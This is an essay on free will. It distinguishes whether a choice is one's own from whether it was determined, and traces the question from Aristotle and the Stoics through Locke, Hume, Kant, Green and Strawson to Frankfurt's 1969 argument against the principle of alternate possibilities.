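# Ownership of the will: whether a choice is one's own, and whether it matters that it was determined

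## What it means to own a choice, and how that differs from its being determined

Suppose a guest at a dinner turns down a glass of wine. Philosophers ask two different questions about a choice like this. The first, causal question is whether the state of the world long before the dinner, together with the laws of nature, already settled that she would refuse. The second is whether the refusal was her own, an expression of what she values and of the reasons she accepts, or came from something in her that she would disown, such as a panic she cannot shake off. Most recent writing on free will deals with the causal question. A smaller tradition, whose best-known modern member is the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, holds that ownership is what counts and that the causal question is separate and less important.

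Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* explains it using two propositions, one describing the entire universe at some past moment, say a hundred million years ago, and the other stating all the laws of nature. If determinism is true, the two together entail a single future, which includes the guest's "no thank you."

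Determinism does not imply that anyone could predict the guest's refusal, since no human being has the knowledge or the intellect for that. It also differs from the claim that every event has a cause. Older writers treated the two as the same, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), every event might have a cause even if the laws gave only probabilities. Determinism is also different from fate. The eighteenth-century philosopher d'Holbach compared a human being to a swimmer whom the current carries along whether he consents or not. Compatibilists and incompatibilists now widely agree that this is a mistake, because in a deterministic world the guest's thinking is one of the causes of what she does. Had she decided otherwise, she would have reached for the glass. Whether our world is deterministic is a question for physics, and the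 interpretation of quantum theory leaves it unsettled. Even if single particles behave randomly, things the size of people might follow deterministic laws closely enough for the philosophical problem to remain.

Compatibilism is the view that free will and responsibility can exist if determinism is true, and incompatibilism is the view that they cannot. Both are claims about what is possible, so neither implies that anyone is or isn't free. An incompatibilist may think that determinism is false and people are free (a position called libertarianism, unrelated to the political kind), or that determinism is true and nobody is free. Others think free will is impossible whether or not determinism is true. One can also give different answers for free will and responsibility. John Martin Fischer, for example, argues that determinism would rule out free will but not responsibility.

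An agent owns a desire, choice or action when it is the agent's own in more than the sense of occurring in that agent, since every desire occurs in somebody. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, compares obsessive thoughts and reckless impulses to bodily tics and seizures. A man with an obsessive thought that the sun is about to explode does not really think that it is. Frankfurt also describes a father who has a sudden, unexpected desire to kill his beloved son. Although the desire is real and occurs in the father, Frankfurt denies that he wants to kill his son or has even a weak reason to do it.

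Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire a person's own rather than something that merely occurs in them. Frankfurt's early answer was that the person must want that desire to be the one that moves them to act. People commonly draw this distinction without knowing anything about physics. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* has a section called "Ownership", separate from its section on causation and control.

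### Two ways determinism might threaten freedom

Incompatibilists have two main complaints about determinism. It seems to take away a person's alternatives, and it seems to put the source of their actions outside them.

The best-known argument about alternatives is the Consequence Argument, which Carl Ginet developed in 1966 and Peter van Inwagen made famous. In three lines it runs:

1. Nobody has any power over the remote past or the laws of nature.
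2. If determinism is true, nobody has any power over the fact that this past and these laws entail everything people will do.
3. So, if determinism is true, nobody has any power over what they will do.

The step to the conclusion assumes that if a person can do nothing about certain facts, he can do nothing about their consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) illustrates this with a poker player who holds two pairs. He can do nothing about the fact that his opponent drew a straight flush, or about the rule that a straight flush beats two pairs, so he can do nothing about having the losing hand.

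Van Inwagen works the argument out for a single case in a 1975 paper, reprinted in *Free Will* (Watson, 1982). A judge would spare a condemned criminal by raising his hand at a certain moment, but he keeps it down. Had he raised it, the world at that moment would have been in a different state. But if determinism is true, the state of the world before the judge's birth, together with the laws of physics, entails the state it was actually in. The judge could therefore have raised his hand only if he could have falsified either a truth about the world before he was born or a law of physics. He could do neither, so he could not have raised his hand.

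In van Inwagen's case, the judge is under no pressure, has not been drugged or hypnotised, and decides after calm and rational deliberation. The decision is his own by every ordinary test, yet the argument still holds. An incompatibilist who relies on it can therefore grant that a determined choice may belong fully to the person who makes it, while objecting that the person could not have chosen otherwise.

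David Lewis gave the most influential compatibilist reply in 1981. He agreed that it would be incredible if the judge could do something that broke a law of nature or caused one to break. He found it much less incredible that the judge could do something such that, if he did it, some law would have been broken, and he thought a compatibilist needs only this weaker ability. Critics object that it is too weak to explain why an agoraphobic who cannot bring himself to choose to go outside is unable to go. The question is still open, but the 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reported a growing consensus that nobody in a deterministic world could ever do otherwise. It therefore matters to compatibilists whether something other than the ability to do otherwise could be the basis of moral responsibility, and ownership is one of the main candidates.

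Some incompatibilists object that determinism prevents us from being the *ultimate* source of our actions, whether or not we could have done otherwise. A woman who picks up a cup of coffee produces that movement, whereas her heartbeat just happens in her. But if determinism is true, conditions sufficient for her picking up the cup existed long before she did. These incompatibilists say that for her to act freely, something the action requires must originate in her, with nothing outside her sufficient to produce it.

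Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, began from the apparent conflict between responsibility and determinism and ended by accepting this demand in full. He held that when we act freely, each of us is "a prime mover unmoved". Frankfurt asked in 1971 why anyone should care about having such a power. He objected that Chisholm had given no reason to deny that a rabbit performs the same miracle when it moves its leg, or to think that a man who interrupts the natural order when he moves his hand would notice any difference.

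Ownership, at least as Frankfurt understands it, depends on how a choice fits with the rest of the person's mind when she makes it, whereas the demand for an ultimate source is about where the causal chain begins. The two are easy to confuse because both concern whether a choice comes from the person. A compatibilist who relies on ownership has to defend the view that the beginning of the chain does not matter, and opponents answer with cases in which somebody has secretly engineered the person's mind.

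### Four refusals

If whether a choice is one's own is a separate question from whether it was determined, there should be examples of all four combinations of answers. An onlooker at the dinner could not tell the four examples apart.

| | The refusal is her own | The refusal is not her own |
|---|---|---|
| **Determined** | She has resolved to keep a clear head and stands by the resolution. The past and the laws fixed both the resolution and the refusal. | A dread of contamination, which she regards as senseless, makes her push the glass away. The past and the laws fixed the dread and its effect. |
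| **Not determined** | The same resolution moves her, but until she spoke the past and the laws left it possible that she would accept. | A random event in her brain sets off a revulsion that has no connection with anything she cares about, and she pushes the glass away. |

The table illustrates the separation but does not prove it. Someone who thinks a choice is mine only if I am its ultimate source will object that the resolution in the upper left-hand box is hers in a weak sense at best. The lower left-hand box is less controversial. Libertarians as well as compatibilists can use this idea of ownership, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry on free will, some libertarians do borrow from theories like Frankfurt's. Eleonore Stump, for one, bases her libertarian account largely on his ideas.

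The random revulsion is evidence against the idea that a choice belongs to a person more fully when nothing fixed it in advance, and so is an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Allison is wondering whether to walk her dog on a cold day. Suppose chance determines whether she thinks of the dog's need for exercise or of the cold. Then she has no control over which reasons occur to her, and a decision based on them depends on luck. Putting the chance later, between the reasons and the decision, does not obviously help. Derk Pereboom, a sceptic about free will, imagines a decision that the agent's motives make about 50 per cent probable. The motives do not determine whether the agent makes the decision, and on the theory he is criticising there is no other cause, so "nothing settles whether the decision will occur".

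Van Inwagen would dispute part of this. He pointed out in 1975 that someone can deny determinism without believing in uncaused events, and he found it wholly implausible that a movement must be random, like a twitch, unless physical law and the distant past completely determine it. He seems right to distinguish being caused from being determined. A resolution can cause a refusal without guaranteeing it, which is all the lower left-hand box requires. But in that case the guest's resolution makes the refusal hers. The indeterminism may give her an alternative, which is what van Inwagen wants from it, but it adds nothing to her ownership of the choice. Many libertarians accept that indeterminism is not enough and say that the agent herself must cause the choice, over and above anything her motives do. Frankfurt thinks the kind of inner harmony that makes a will free could result from either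 a sequence of causes or blind luck.

### Three claims of different strength

The claim "what matters is whose choice it is" can mean at least three things. They need different kinds of evidence, and later sections test them separately.

The weakest claim, separability, is that whether a choice is the agent's own does not depend on whether it was determined. Frankfurt claims about this much in his 1971 essay, where he describes his conception of free will as apparently neutral on determinism. Watson says in a 1975 essay that the difference between free and unfree actions, as people normally discern it, has nothing to do with whether determinism is true. He adds that he is not defending compatibilism, which may be unacceptable for other reasons. The evidence for separability comes from examples and from analysis of what ownership is. The claim would fail if a choice could be one's own only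 with the right sort of history, and no deterministic history were of that sort.

A stronger view, the priority claim, is that ownership matters more than determinism does for freedom, responsibility or self-respect. By 2004 Frankfurt was defending this claim about freedom. He called the supposed opposition between free will and determinism a "red herring" and argued that being subject to causes limits our power but not our freedom. He thought someone has all the freedom a finite creature can reasonably hope for if she acts wholeheartedly on motives she is glad to have. To assess this, we need to know what people want freedom for, which examples of disowned desires cannot settle by themselves. Whether ownership matters more than determinism may also depend on whether we are asking about freedom, responsibility or self-respect. A woman looking back on her life might care most about whether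 she acted on her own values, yet think that a court about to punish her should care whether she could have done anything else.

The sufficiency claim is that ownership is enough for responsibility. Frankfurt came close to it in 1971, when he argued that if a person did what he wanted to do because he wanted to, and was moved by the desire he wanted to be moved by, then whether he had any alternative is "quite irrelevant" to his responsibility. Taken literally, the sufficiency claim is too strong, because responsibility also requires some awareness of what one is doing. If a host pours wine that he has no way of knowing is contaminated, the choice is entirely his own, but he is not to blame for the illness that follows. On the serious version of the claim, which concerns only control, a person who knows what she is doing is responsible for a choice if it is her own.

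The claim that owning a choice is enough to make someone responsible for it is ambiguous, because philosophers use "responsible" in more than one sense. An action may show what someone is like (attributability) without making it fair to blame or punish them for it (accountability). The claim is much more plausible for attributability. It also doesn't establish compatibilism by itself. A philosopher could accept it and remain an incompatibilist by holding that nobody owns a choice that the distant past had already fixed.

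## Earlier accounts of action as the agent's own, from Aristotle to the 1960s

Philosophers asked which actions belong to a person long before anyone had stated determinism clearly. Aristotle gave the first extended treatment in the fourth century BCE. He started by observing that we praise and blame people for what they do voluntarily and pardon or pity them for the rest, so anyone who studies virtue or makes laws needs to know which actions are voluntary.

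In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls an action voluntary when its "moving principle" is in the agent and the agent knows the circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, this simply means that the person's own beliefs, desires and character explain the action. An action is not voluntary if its cause lies outside the person and he contributes nothing, as when a wind carries him off. Nor is it voluntary if he doesn't know a particular fact about what he is doing, as when he gives someone a drink to save him and it kills him.

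Many acts count as voluntary under this test. A captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm does so voluntarily, although nobody would choose to do this for its own sake. Aristotle also denies that pleasure can force anyone to act. Everyone does everything for the sake of something pleasant or noble, so if such objects compelled us, all our acts would be compulsory. Nor can a man reasonably take credit for his noble acts and blame the attraction of pleasant things for his base ones. Acts done from anger or appetite are also voluntary, because Aristotle thinks that the irrational passions are no less human than reason, and that what a man does from them is therefore his own doing. Frankfurt later disagreed, because he thinks a man's passion can be external to him.

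Animals and small children act voluntarily by this standard, but they are incapable of virtue or vice. Adults can also choose, and Aristotle defines choice as "deliberate desire of things in our own power". A doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. He takes that end for granted, works back through the possible means until he reaches something he can do now, and then wants to do it. A chosen action comes from the person's reasoning as well as his appetites, and Aristotle thinks choices are a better guide to character than actions.

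The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Aristotle calls choice the origin of action, and desire and practical reason the origin of choice. An origin can therefore have an origin of its own, so being the origin of an action does not make the agent an absolute beginning.

### Whether we make our own characters

Aristotle considers the objection that a careless man may just be the kind of man who doesn't take care. More generally, the objection goes, everyone pursues what seems good to him, and what seems good to him depends on his character, so how can he help it?

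Aristotle replies that people become careless by living carelessly, unjust by cheating, and self-indulgent by spending their time in drinking bouts. Once a man's character has set, he can't change it at will, just as a man who made himself ill by ignoring his doctors can't get well by wishing. Someone who has let go of a stone can't call it back, but it was in his power to throw it. Aristotle concludes cautiously that we are "somehow partly responsible for our states of character". He adds that anyone who denies this about vice must deny it about virtue too, since good and bad people stand in the same relation to the ends that appeal to them. This second argument shows only that a person who excuses the wicked on this ground must also stop praising the good, not that we are responsible for our characters.

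The reply seems to start a regress. If a man is responsible for cheating now only because his earlier acts made him a cheat, we can ask what caused those acts, and so on back to a childhood and an inheritance he did not choose. Some scholars have suggested that Aristotle believed there were breaks in the causal chain, or that some character-forming acts were not caused by earlier character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that it is hard to see how a break would give a person more control over what he becomes, and that Aristotle apparently never noticed the difficulty. He seems to have thought it enough that we must mention a man's own past actions to explain how he became what he is.

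Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle was a compatibilist. Sakezles, in *Aristotle and Chrysippus on the Psychology of Human Action*, sets out the evidence on each side. Aristotle says repeatedly that anyone who has the power to do something also has the power to refrain, which suggests a libertarian view. But he also says that the unjust man can no longer be anything else, and elsewhere he writes as if a person's beliefs and desires make his action inevitable. Stephen Everson reads the phrase usually translated "up to us" as meaning only that the action depends causally on the agent, which would make Aristotle the first compatibilist. Richard Sorabji defends the libertarian reading. Sakezles thinks Aristotle was ambivalent and repeatedly encountered the problem without seeing all of it, which seems the most natural reading of the mixed evidence. It also gives the separability claim some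 modest support, since Aristotle could work out in detail which actions are a person's own without asking whether earlier causes had settled them, though we don't know how he would have answered that question.

### Chrysippus and the cylinder

The Stoics had to ask whether a determined choice could be one's own, because they believed that a divine and rational order runs through the whole world and causes every event, including every human decision. In *Noctes Atticae* (translated 1927), a Roman miscellany of the second century CE, Gellius reports their opponents' objection that if fate moves everything, people do not commit crimes voluntarily and the law should not punish them.

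Chrysippus (about 280 to 207 BCE), the third head of the Stoic school, answered with a comparison that depends on the Stoic account of how people act. When the guest at the dinner sees the wine, it strikes her as a good thing to drink. The Stoics called this an impression, and she has no control over receiving it. A hungry dog that receives an impression of meat goes for the meat, but a human being uses reason to judge the impression and acts on it only if she assents, that is, accepts that this is the thing to do. Assent can be quick and need not involve conscious weighing. A man who hits someone the moment he hears an insult has assented to the thought that he ought to hit back.

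A stone cylinder at the top of a slope will not move until somebody pushes it, and in the same way assent never occurs without an impression to prompt it. The push only starts the motion. The cylinder then keeps rolling by its own nature because of its shape, which corresponds to the person's character or state of mind. The rolling corresponds to the assent and the action that follows. Cicero's version of the comparison also includes a cone, which spins when somebody pushes it. Equal pushes produce different motions in different bodies, just as one guest drinks a glass of wine and another declines the same glass because they differ in character or state of mind.

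Chrysippus concluded that assent is in our power even though it has causes, and that we are responsible for what we do through it. The details of his theory are hard to recover. Cicero says that he distinguished "complete and principal" causes from "auxiliary and proximate" ones, and held that fate works only through the second kind. On the usual interpretation, the impression is the auxiliary cause and the person's own nature is the principal one. Sakezles prefers Susanne Bobzien's view that both are auxiliary and neither makes the action necessary by itself, but that the person's nature still bears the main responsibility.

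Šuster (2021), in *Chrysippus, Cylinder, Causation and Compatibilism*, admits that Chrysippus's comparison with the cylinder offers little to anyone who isn't already convinced that the cylinder moves because of its own nature rather than the push. He thinks the comparison is useful because it helps us to separate in imagination the conditions of an action that matter for responsibility from the many others that combine to produce it, much as a fire investigator names the short circuit as the cause and leaves out the oxygen. This is fair, but the comparison doesn't justify picking out character. An investigator picks out the short circuit because it is abnormal, unlike the presence of oxygen. Chrysippus needs a different reason, one that explains why character should count as the person rather than as one more thing that happened to the person.

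Sakezles argues that Aristotle and Chrysippus hold people responsible for the same actions on nearly the same grounds. Impulse, the movement of the mind towards an action, supplies the internal origin that Aristotle required, and assent supplies the knowledge of what one is doing. But the Stoics dropped the requirement that one be able to do otherwise. They said that an action is up to us if it comes about *through* us. Suppose a father promises his daughter a piece of cake if she finishes her dinner. A truly good father cannot break the promise to eat the cake himself, and if he could, there would be something wrong with him. If praise required the ability to do otherwise, we could never praise people of perfect virtue for acting well, which the Stoics thought absurd.

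The Stoics also used "free" more narrowly than "responsible". The wise man and the fool both act by their own assent, so both are responsible, but only the wise man is free. Epictetus compared the fool to a slave, and Marcus Aurelius compared him to a puppet that his irrational impulses jerk about. These impulses are alien to the fool in the sense that they conflict with the rational nature he shares with all human beings, though he may be content with them.

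### Alexander's reply, and the shape of the cylinder

Around 200 CE, Alexander of Aphrodisias, the leading ancient commentator on Aristotle, used Chrysippus's cylinder analogy to argue against him. A cylinder on a slope has to roll when someone pushes it, and whether it rolls is not up to the cylinder. If Chrysippus is right, a vicious man's nature compels him to do wrong by the same kind of internal necessity, so he is still compelled even though the cause is inside him rather than outside.

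This position rests on Alexander's view of blame. He thought that when we regret a choice, we blame ourselves because we believe we were able not to make it, and that we blame others on the same assumption. Saying that they would have acted differently in different circumstances does not justify this blame, because they had to act in the circumstances they were in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexander of Aphrodisias*, he originated the position now called libertarianism by holding that an action is truly free only if, at the time, the agent can either do it or not do it. Some historians instead credit Carneades, who had argued more than three centuries earlier that a "voluntary motion of the mind" needs no prior cause outside itself. Alexander thought that the person causes such actions, and that nothing settles beforehand which of her motives she will act on.

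The Stoics could answer part of this. By Alexander's own account, they said that an animal's movements, unlike a stone's rolling, are in its power, because they come about through its impulse and assent, whereas a stone moves because of its weight. So they had a principled way to distinguish people from cylinders, but no reply that would satisfy someone who thinks responsibility requires an open alternative, because they did not believe in open alternatives. Alexander in turn had to concede that a perfectly good man cannot act viciously, though he said that such a man usually has some leeway in exactly how he acts well. He also said that we praise the man because becoming good was up to him, while we merely honour the gods, who are good by nature. This is a return to Aristotle's view of character, and it faces the same regress.

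The other worry about the cylinder is that it did not make itself round. If fate arranges everything, it arranged the man's character as well as the sight that provoked him. Gellius reports that Chrysippus accepted this openly. Some minds, he said, are well made by nature and withstand whatever fate sends against them. Others are rough, ignorant and unsupported by education, and they plunge into one wrong after another with little or no provocation. He called it "fated and inevitable" that bad characters should do wrong. Yet he would not let criminals take refuge in fate as if it were a temple, because the recklessness was theirs. Gellius quotes Cicero's verdict that Chrysippus, for all his efforts, got stuck trying to explain how fate can rule everything and still leave us some control over our conduct.

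Plotinus, the third-century founder of Neoplatonism, argued that if a god works his will through human beings, our decisions come from something outside us and are not really our own. We are then no more agents than our feet are when we kick something. A Stoic would reply that we move ourselves even while fate moves us, since we, unlike a foot, judge whether to kick. But this reply depends on the claim that a mind's present workings can make a choice its own, whatever gave it those workings. Chrysippus had asserted that claim without defending it. Aristotle had tried to avoid needing it by tracing a person's character back to their earlier choices. Most later disagreements about ownership are about whether Chrysippus or Aristotle was right.

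### Locke, Hume and the turnspit

John Locke thought that much of the dispute rested on a badly put question. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), he treated the will as one power, that of preferring to do something or not to do it, and freedom as another, that of acting or not acting as one prefers. Since only agents have powers, he argued, we should ask "whether a man be free", because asking whether the will is free makes as little sense as asking whether someone's sleep is swift or his virtue square.

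Locke's best-known example separates willingness from freedom. Somebody carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he longs to talk to, and locks the door. The man wakes, is delighted with the company and stays. He stays willingly, but he isn't free, because he could not leave. Yet the locked door makes no difference to why he stays. His staying expresses his own preference as fully as it would if the door were open, so a choice can be a person's own even when he has no alternative. Locke did not draw this conclusion. He was interested in freedom, and he thought the lock took it away.

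Locke was suspicious of the further question whether a man is free to *will* as he likes. He thought that saying yes implies that each act of will is determined by another, without end. But in the second edition of the *Essay* (1694), he described a power that comes close to this freedom. We can usually hold off from satisfying a desire while we consider whether satisfying it would really make us happy, and he called this power the source of all liberty. On this account a person can pause to examine any of her desires, but Locke does not say that some of them are more her own than others.

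David Hume thought the link between a person and her action had to be causal. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he defined liberty much as Locke had, as a power of acting or not acting according to what one wills, and said that everyone who is not a prisoner in chains has it. He then argued that a person is responsible for an action only if it was caused by something lasting in her character. An action is over almost as soon as it occurs, so without such a cause nothing would remain in her to be the object of anger or praise, and she would be as innocent after a terrible crime as on the day she was born.

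Hume thought that ordinary practice supports this. We blame people less for what they do hastily than for what they plan, because a hasty act is weaker evidence of a lasting trait. We forgive those who repent and reform, because the bad act no longer corresponds to anything in them. The theory has more trouble with acts that are out of character. A kind man who knowingly does something cruel once in his life seems fully to blame for it, even if it reveals little about his usual character. Hume could say that some cruelty must have been in him. But if any motive that leads to action counts as part of a person's character, then everything people do on purpose comes from their character, and we can't use the theory to distinguish which of their actions are more truly their own.

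Immanuel Kant rejected this line of defence. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he called the idea that I am free whenever the cause of my action lies within me a "wretched subterfuge". In the passage that Šuster quotes, Kant says such freedom would be no better than "the freedom of a turnspit", a device for roasting meat that keeps turning by itself once wound up. Leibniz, one of the philosophers Kant had in mind, had praised Chrysippus for saying that vice comes from the original constitution of some minds.

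Kant's reason is that the past is no longer in my control when I act. If the past determined the thoughts and desires that now determine my action, the action is out of my control too, and it makes no difference that its causes are thoughts and desires rather than springs and weights. Šuster objects that critics who treat the cylinder as a machine misread it, since Chrysippus wanted only to separate the causes that matter morally from those that do not. He is right about Chrysippus, but this does not answer Kant. An opponent can agree that people are nothing like machines, and that character is the cause that matters, and still ask how I can be responsible for acting from my character when the distant past fixed every feature of it.

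Kant's own solution was that a person's actions, as events in time, have determining causes like all other events, but the person as she is in herself is not in time, and in that capacity she gives herself the character that her actions display. Few philosophers have found this believable, but it shows how much Kant thought it would take to make a character one's own.

### Green on identifying oneself with a desire

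Thomas Hill Green, an Oxford philosopher influenced by Kant and Hegel, came closer than any of these writers to the vocabulary of the recent debate. In *Prolegomena to Ethics*, published in 1883, the year after his death, he asked what turns a want into a motive. His example is Esau, who in the Book of Genesis is hungry and sells his birthright to his brother for a bowl of stew. In Green's view, Esau's motive was the idea of himself enjoying the stew, rather than the hunger itself. Esau took satisfying his hunger to be, for the moment, his own good. Hunger is an animal want, and if it had produced the sale directly, as a tickle produces a sneeze, the sale would not have been Esau's act in any sense that would let us blame him.

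So Green holds that the person does something between wanting and acting. A man may be aware of several desires at once without yet having a motive. He acquires one when he identifies himself with one of the desires and sets himself to realise its object. Green wrote that "the will is simply the man", meaning that in willing the whole person expresses himself as he then is, rather than looking on while the strongest desire prevails.

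Green agreed that a person's character and circumstances together determine what he does, and he saw no freedom in a choice without a motive. But he denied that motives are natural events. He thought a motive exists only because a self-conscious being has made some want its own, and that self-consciousness could not itself be a product of nature. He therefore rejected the view that human beings are merely links in a chain of natural causes. Someone who does not share his metaphysics can keep his account of motives, but would then have to explain where the self that makes a want its own comes from.

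Henry Sidgwick, the Cambridge moral philosopher, criticised Green in lectures published posthumously in 1902. He objected that Green had left no room for the familiar experience of doing what we know to be wrong and bad for us, without regarding it as our good even at the moment of giving in. A man who takes another drink in this frame of mind acts voluntarily, and we blame him, yet he does not seem to have identified his good with the drink.

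Green could answer that Sidgwick's drinker must have identified himself with the desire, since he acted on it. But identification would then mean only acting on a desire intentionally, and we could never use it to show that a person had been moved by a desire he did not endorse. If identification means something more, such as regarding the desire's object as good, the drinker acts without it. Any theory that explains ownership by identification faces this difficulty.

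Green's phrase "identifies himself with" would become a technical term for Frankfurt, who also began with the difference between wanting something and standing behind the want. This striking similarity is not by itself evidence that anyone took the idea from Green. Their aims also differed greatly, since Green used identification to explain what all willed actions have in common, whereas Frankfurt wanted it to distinguish some willed actions from others.

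### Causes without constraint

English-speaking philosophers of the early twentieth century mostly gave up Green's metaphysics and went back to Hume. The American philosopher Dickinson Miller, writing as R. E. Hobart, argued in "Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It" (1934) that free will means that the self decides. He held that a person's self includes her character, desires and ways of thinking, and is not something separate that stands behind them. So for her to decide is for these to determine the decision. To the extent that a decision is undetermined, it does not come from her, and a "freakish demon" might as well have put it into her mind. Hobart compared such a decision to finding that one's legs had sprung up and carried one somewhere one did not want to go.

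He claimed only that determination holds as far as free will does, not that the whole world is deterministic. He thought it absurd to complain that nobody makes her own character, because a woman would have to exist before her original self in order to make it. He saw nothing humiliating in being unable to do something self-contradictory. We admire people for the stuff they are made of, without first asking whether they made it themselves.

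Philippa Foot replied to Hobart in 1957 that an action can come from a person's motives without being guaranteed by them. Van Inwagen later drew a similar distinction between being caused and being determined. When we say that a man acted from ambition, we explain what he did without committing ourselves to a law that anyone equally ambitious would have done the same. If Foot is right, and she seems to be, Hobart showed that an action must be suitably connected to a person's character to be hers, but not that the connection must be deterministic. This supports separability, but it is weaker than the claim in Hobart's title.

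In "Freedom and Necessity" (1946), A. J. Ayer proposed contrasting freedom with constraint, not causation. I am not free if a man forces me to act at gunpoint, but not every cause constrains me. On Ayer's account, my action is free if I would have acted otherwise had I chosen to, nobody compelled me, and my action was voluntary in the sense that a kleptomaniac's theft is not.

An ordinary thief decides to steal, and if he had decided not to, he would have left the goods alone. A kleptomaniac may not decide at all, or if he does, his decision makes no difference, because he would steal whatever he resolved. This constraint comes from inside the person, and Ayer has a clear test for it, which is whether the decision has any effect. The test therefore works for a man who resolves to leave the shop empty-handed and takes a watch anyway. But a compulsion can also act on the decision itself. Suppose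 the craving leads the man to decide to steal, so that he plans the theft carefully and would have refrained if he had decided to refrain. Ayer's test gives the same result for him as for the ordinary thief.

In his 1964 lecture, Roderick Chisholm attacked the claim, often made by compatibilists, that "he could have done otherwise" means only that he would have done otherwise if he had chosen to. Chisholm imagined a murderer who would not have shot if he had chosen not to, and supposed that the man could not have chosen not to shoot. The murderer then could not have done otherwise, even though he would have done otherwise if he had chosen to. Since the conditional statement can be true when "he could have done otherwise" is false, the two do not mean the same thing.

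Chisholm also made a comparison that Alexander would have recognised, between a weak-willed man and a badly built dam. Just as the dam had to break, given the flood and the way it was built, the man had to give in, given his flood of desire and his weakness. Saying that the desire and the weakness were his own only raises the question of whether he was responsible for having them. Chisholm took his model of the agent as an unmoved mover from a line of Aristotle's *Physics*, in which a staff moves a stone, a hand moves the staff and a man moves the hand. Aristotle, as we saw, was content for the man to have causes too.

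Chisholm's objection refutes the simple analysis of "could have done otherwise", but it does not settle what responsibility requires. A philosopher can agree that the murderer had no alternative and still deny that he needed one to be responsible.

### What excuses are about

In "Freedom and Resentment", a 1962 lecture to the British Academy, P. F. Strawson approached the matter from the wronged person's point of view. He complained that both sides had forgotten what responsibility is like in ordinary life. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he does it out of contempt, but I will resent it only in the second case. Strawson called resentment, gratitude and forgiveness "reactive attitudes", meaning responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show us in their actions.

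He then looked at what makes resentment go away. Some pleas, such as "he didn't mean to" or "they left him no alternative", give us reason to think the injury did not express the ill will it seemed to, but we can still resent the person on other occasions. Other pleas give us reason to see the person himself differently, either temporarily ("he wasn't himself", "he has been under great strain") or more lastingly, because he is a small child or his mind is deranged. We take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards such a person, and manage, treat or train him rather than quarrel with him.

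None of these pleas amounts to saying that the action had causes. Determinism would not imply that nobody ever means any harm, since people plainly do, or that everyone is deranged, since abnormality cannot be the universal condition. Strawson also thought that we could not give up the reactive attitudes altogether for the sake of a theory, because they are part of having human relationships. Hume had said something similar about our feelings of approval and blame.

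Strawson's argument is stronger as a description of excuses than as a defence of compatibilism. An incompatibilist can agree that we never excuse a man on the ground that his action was determined, and suggest that this is because we rarely think about determinism. She can also ask why derangement is an excuse. If the answer is that a deranged man cannot help what he does, she will say that determinism would put all of us in the same position for a different reason. To answer her, Strawson needs to explain what the deranged man lacks that the rest of us have whether or not determinism is true, and his description of the excuses does not include this.

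The plea "he wasn't himself" shows this lack clearly. Strawson remarked that we do not resent the man he is for what was done by the man he is not. Everybody understands this, though it is literally nonsense, since there is only one man. Suppose that the dinner guest has resolved to keep a clear head, but a craving she detests overcomes her. She takes the glass knowingly, nobody forces her, and the act originates in her. The craving may be one of her most lasting traits, as Hume required, and she would have refused if she had decided to, which satisfies Ayer. Green would have to say that she identified herself with the craving when she took the wine. The Stoics could call the craving alien, but they would say the same of a contented drunkard's craving. She says that the wine isn't really what she wants, and in 1964 no theory in this tradition could explain how that might be true when the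 desire for it was undeniably hers.

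## Frankfurt's theory of the will, 1969 to 1971

In 1971 Frankfurt explained how a desire can be undeniably the guest's and still not be what she really wants. Two years earlier, in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) had attacked what he called the principle of alternate possibilities, which holds that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she could have done otherwise. If the principle is true, responsibility cannot rest on ownership alone, since a choice might be fully the guest's own although no other was open to her. Most compatibilists and incompatibilists accepted the principle and argued only about whether determinism would take away the ability to do otherwise.

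Frankfurt thought the principle seemed obvious because of the examples people use to illustrate it. When a gunman threatens someone, or a hypnotist gives an irresistible suggestion, the threat or suggestion both makes the person act and leaves them no alternative. We excuse such people, but these examples don't show which of the two facts excuses them. To find out, we need a case in which something removes the alternatives without helping to produce the action.

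Frankfurt began with a man called Jones, who has decided for his own reasons to do something when somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, he is not responsible for the act. Suppose instead that he takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but acts entirely for his original reasons. Frankfurt held that he is then just as responsible as if nobody had threatened him. A defender of the principle that responsibility requires alternatives can reply that Jones still had one, because he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty.

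So Frankfurt replaced the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not interfere. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones is going to decide against the action, he will make Jones decide to do it and carry it out. Black's method could be a potion, hypnosis, or direct control of Jones's nerve cells, as long as it would leave Jones unable to do otherwise. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided the decision or the action, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

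Philosophers now call stories with this structure Frankfurt cases, though Robert Nozick had used a similar one in lectures. Locke's man in the locked room is a less effective forerunner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) notes that the man could have decided to leave and tried the door, so perhaps we hold him responsible only for deciding to stay. Black's plan would also prevent Jones from deciding otherwise.

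Without Black, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons. The fact that Jones could not have done otherwise therefore does not explain what he did, and Frankfurt concluded that it would be gratuitous to give that fact any weight in judging him. On this view, responsibility depends on why a person acted, not on what else he could have done.

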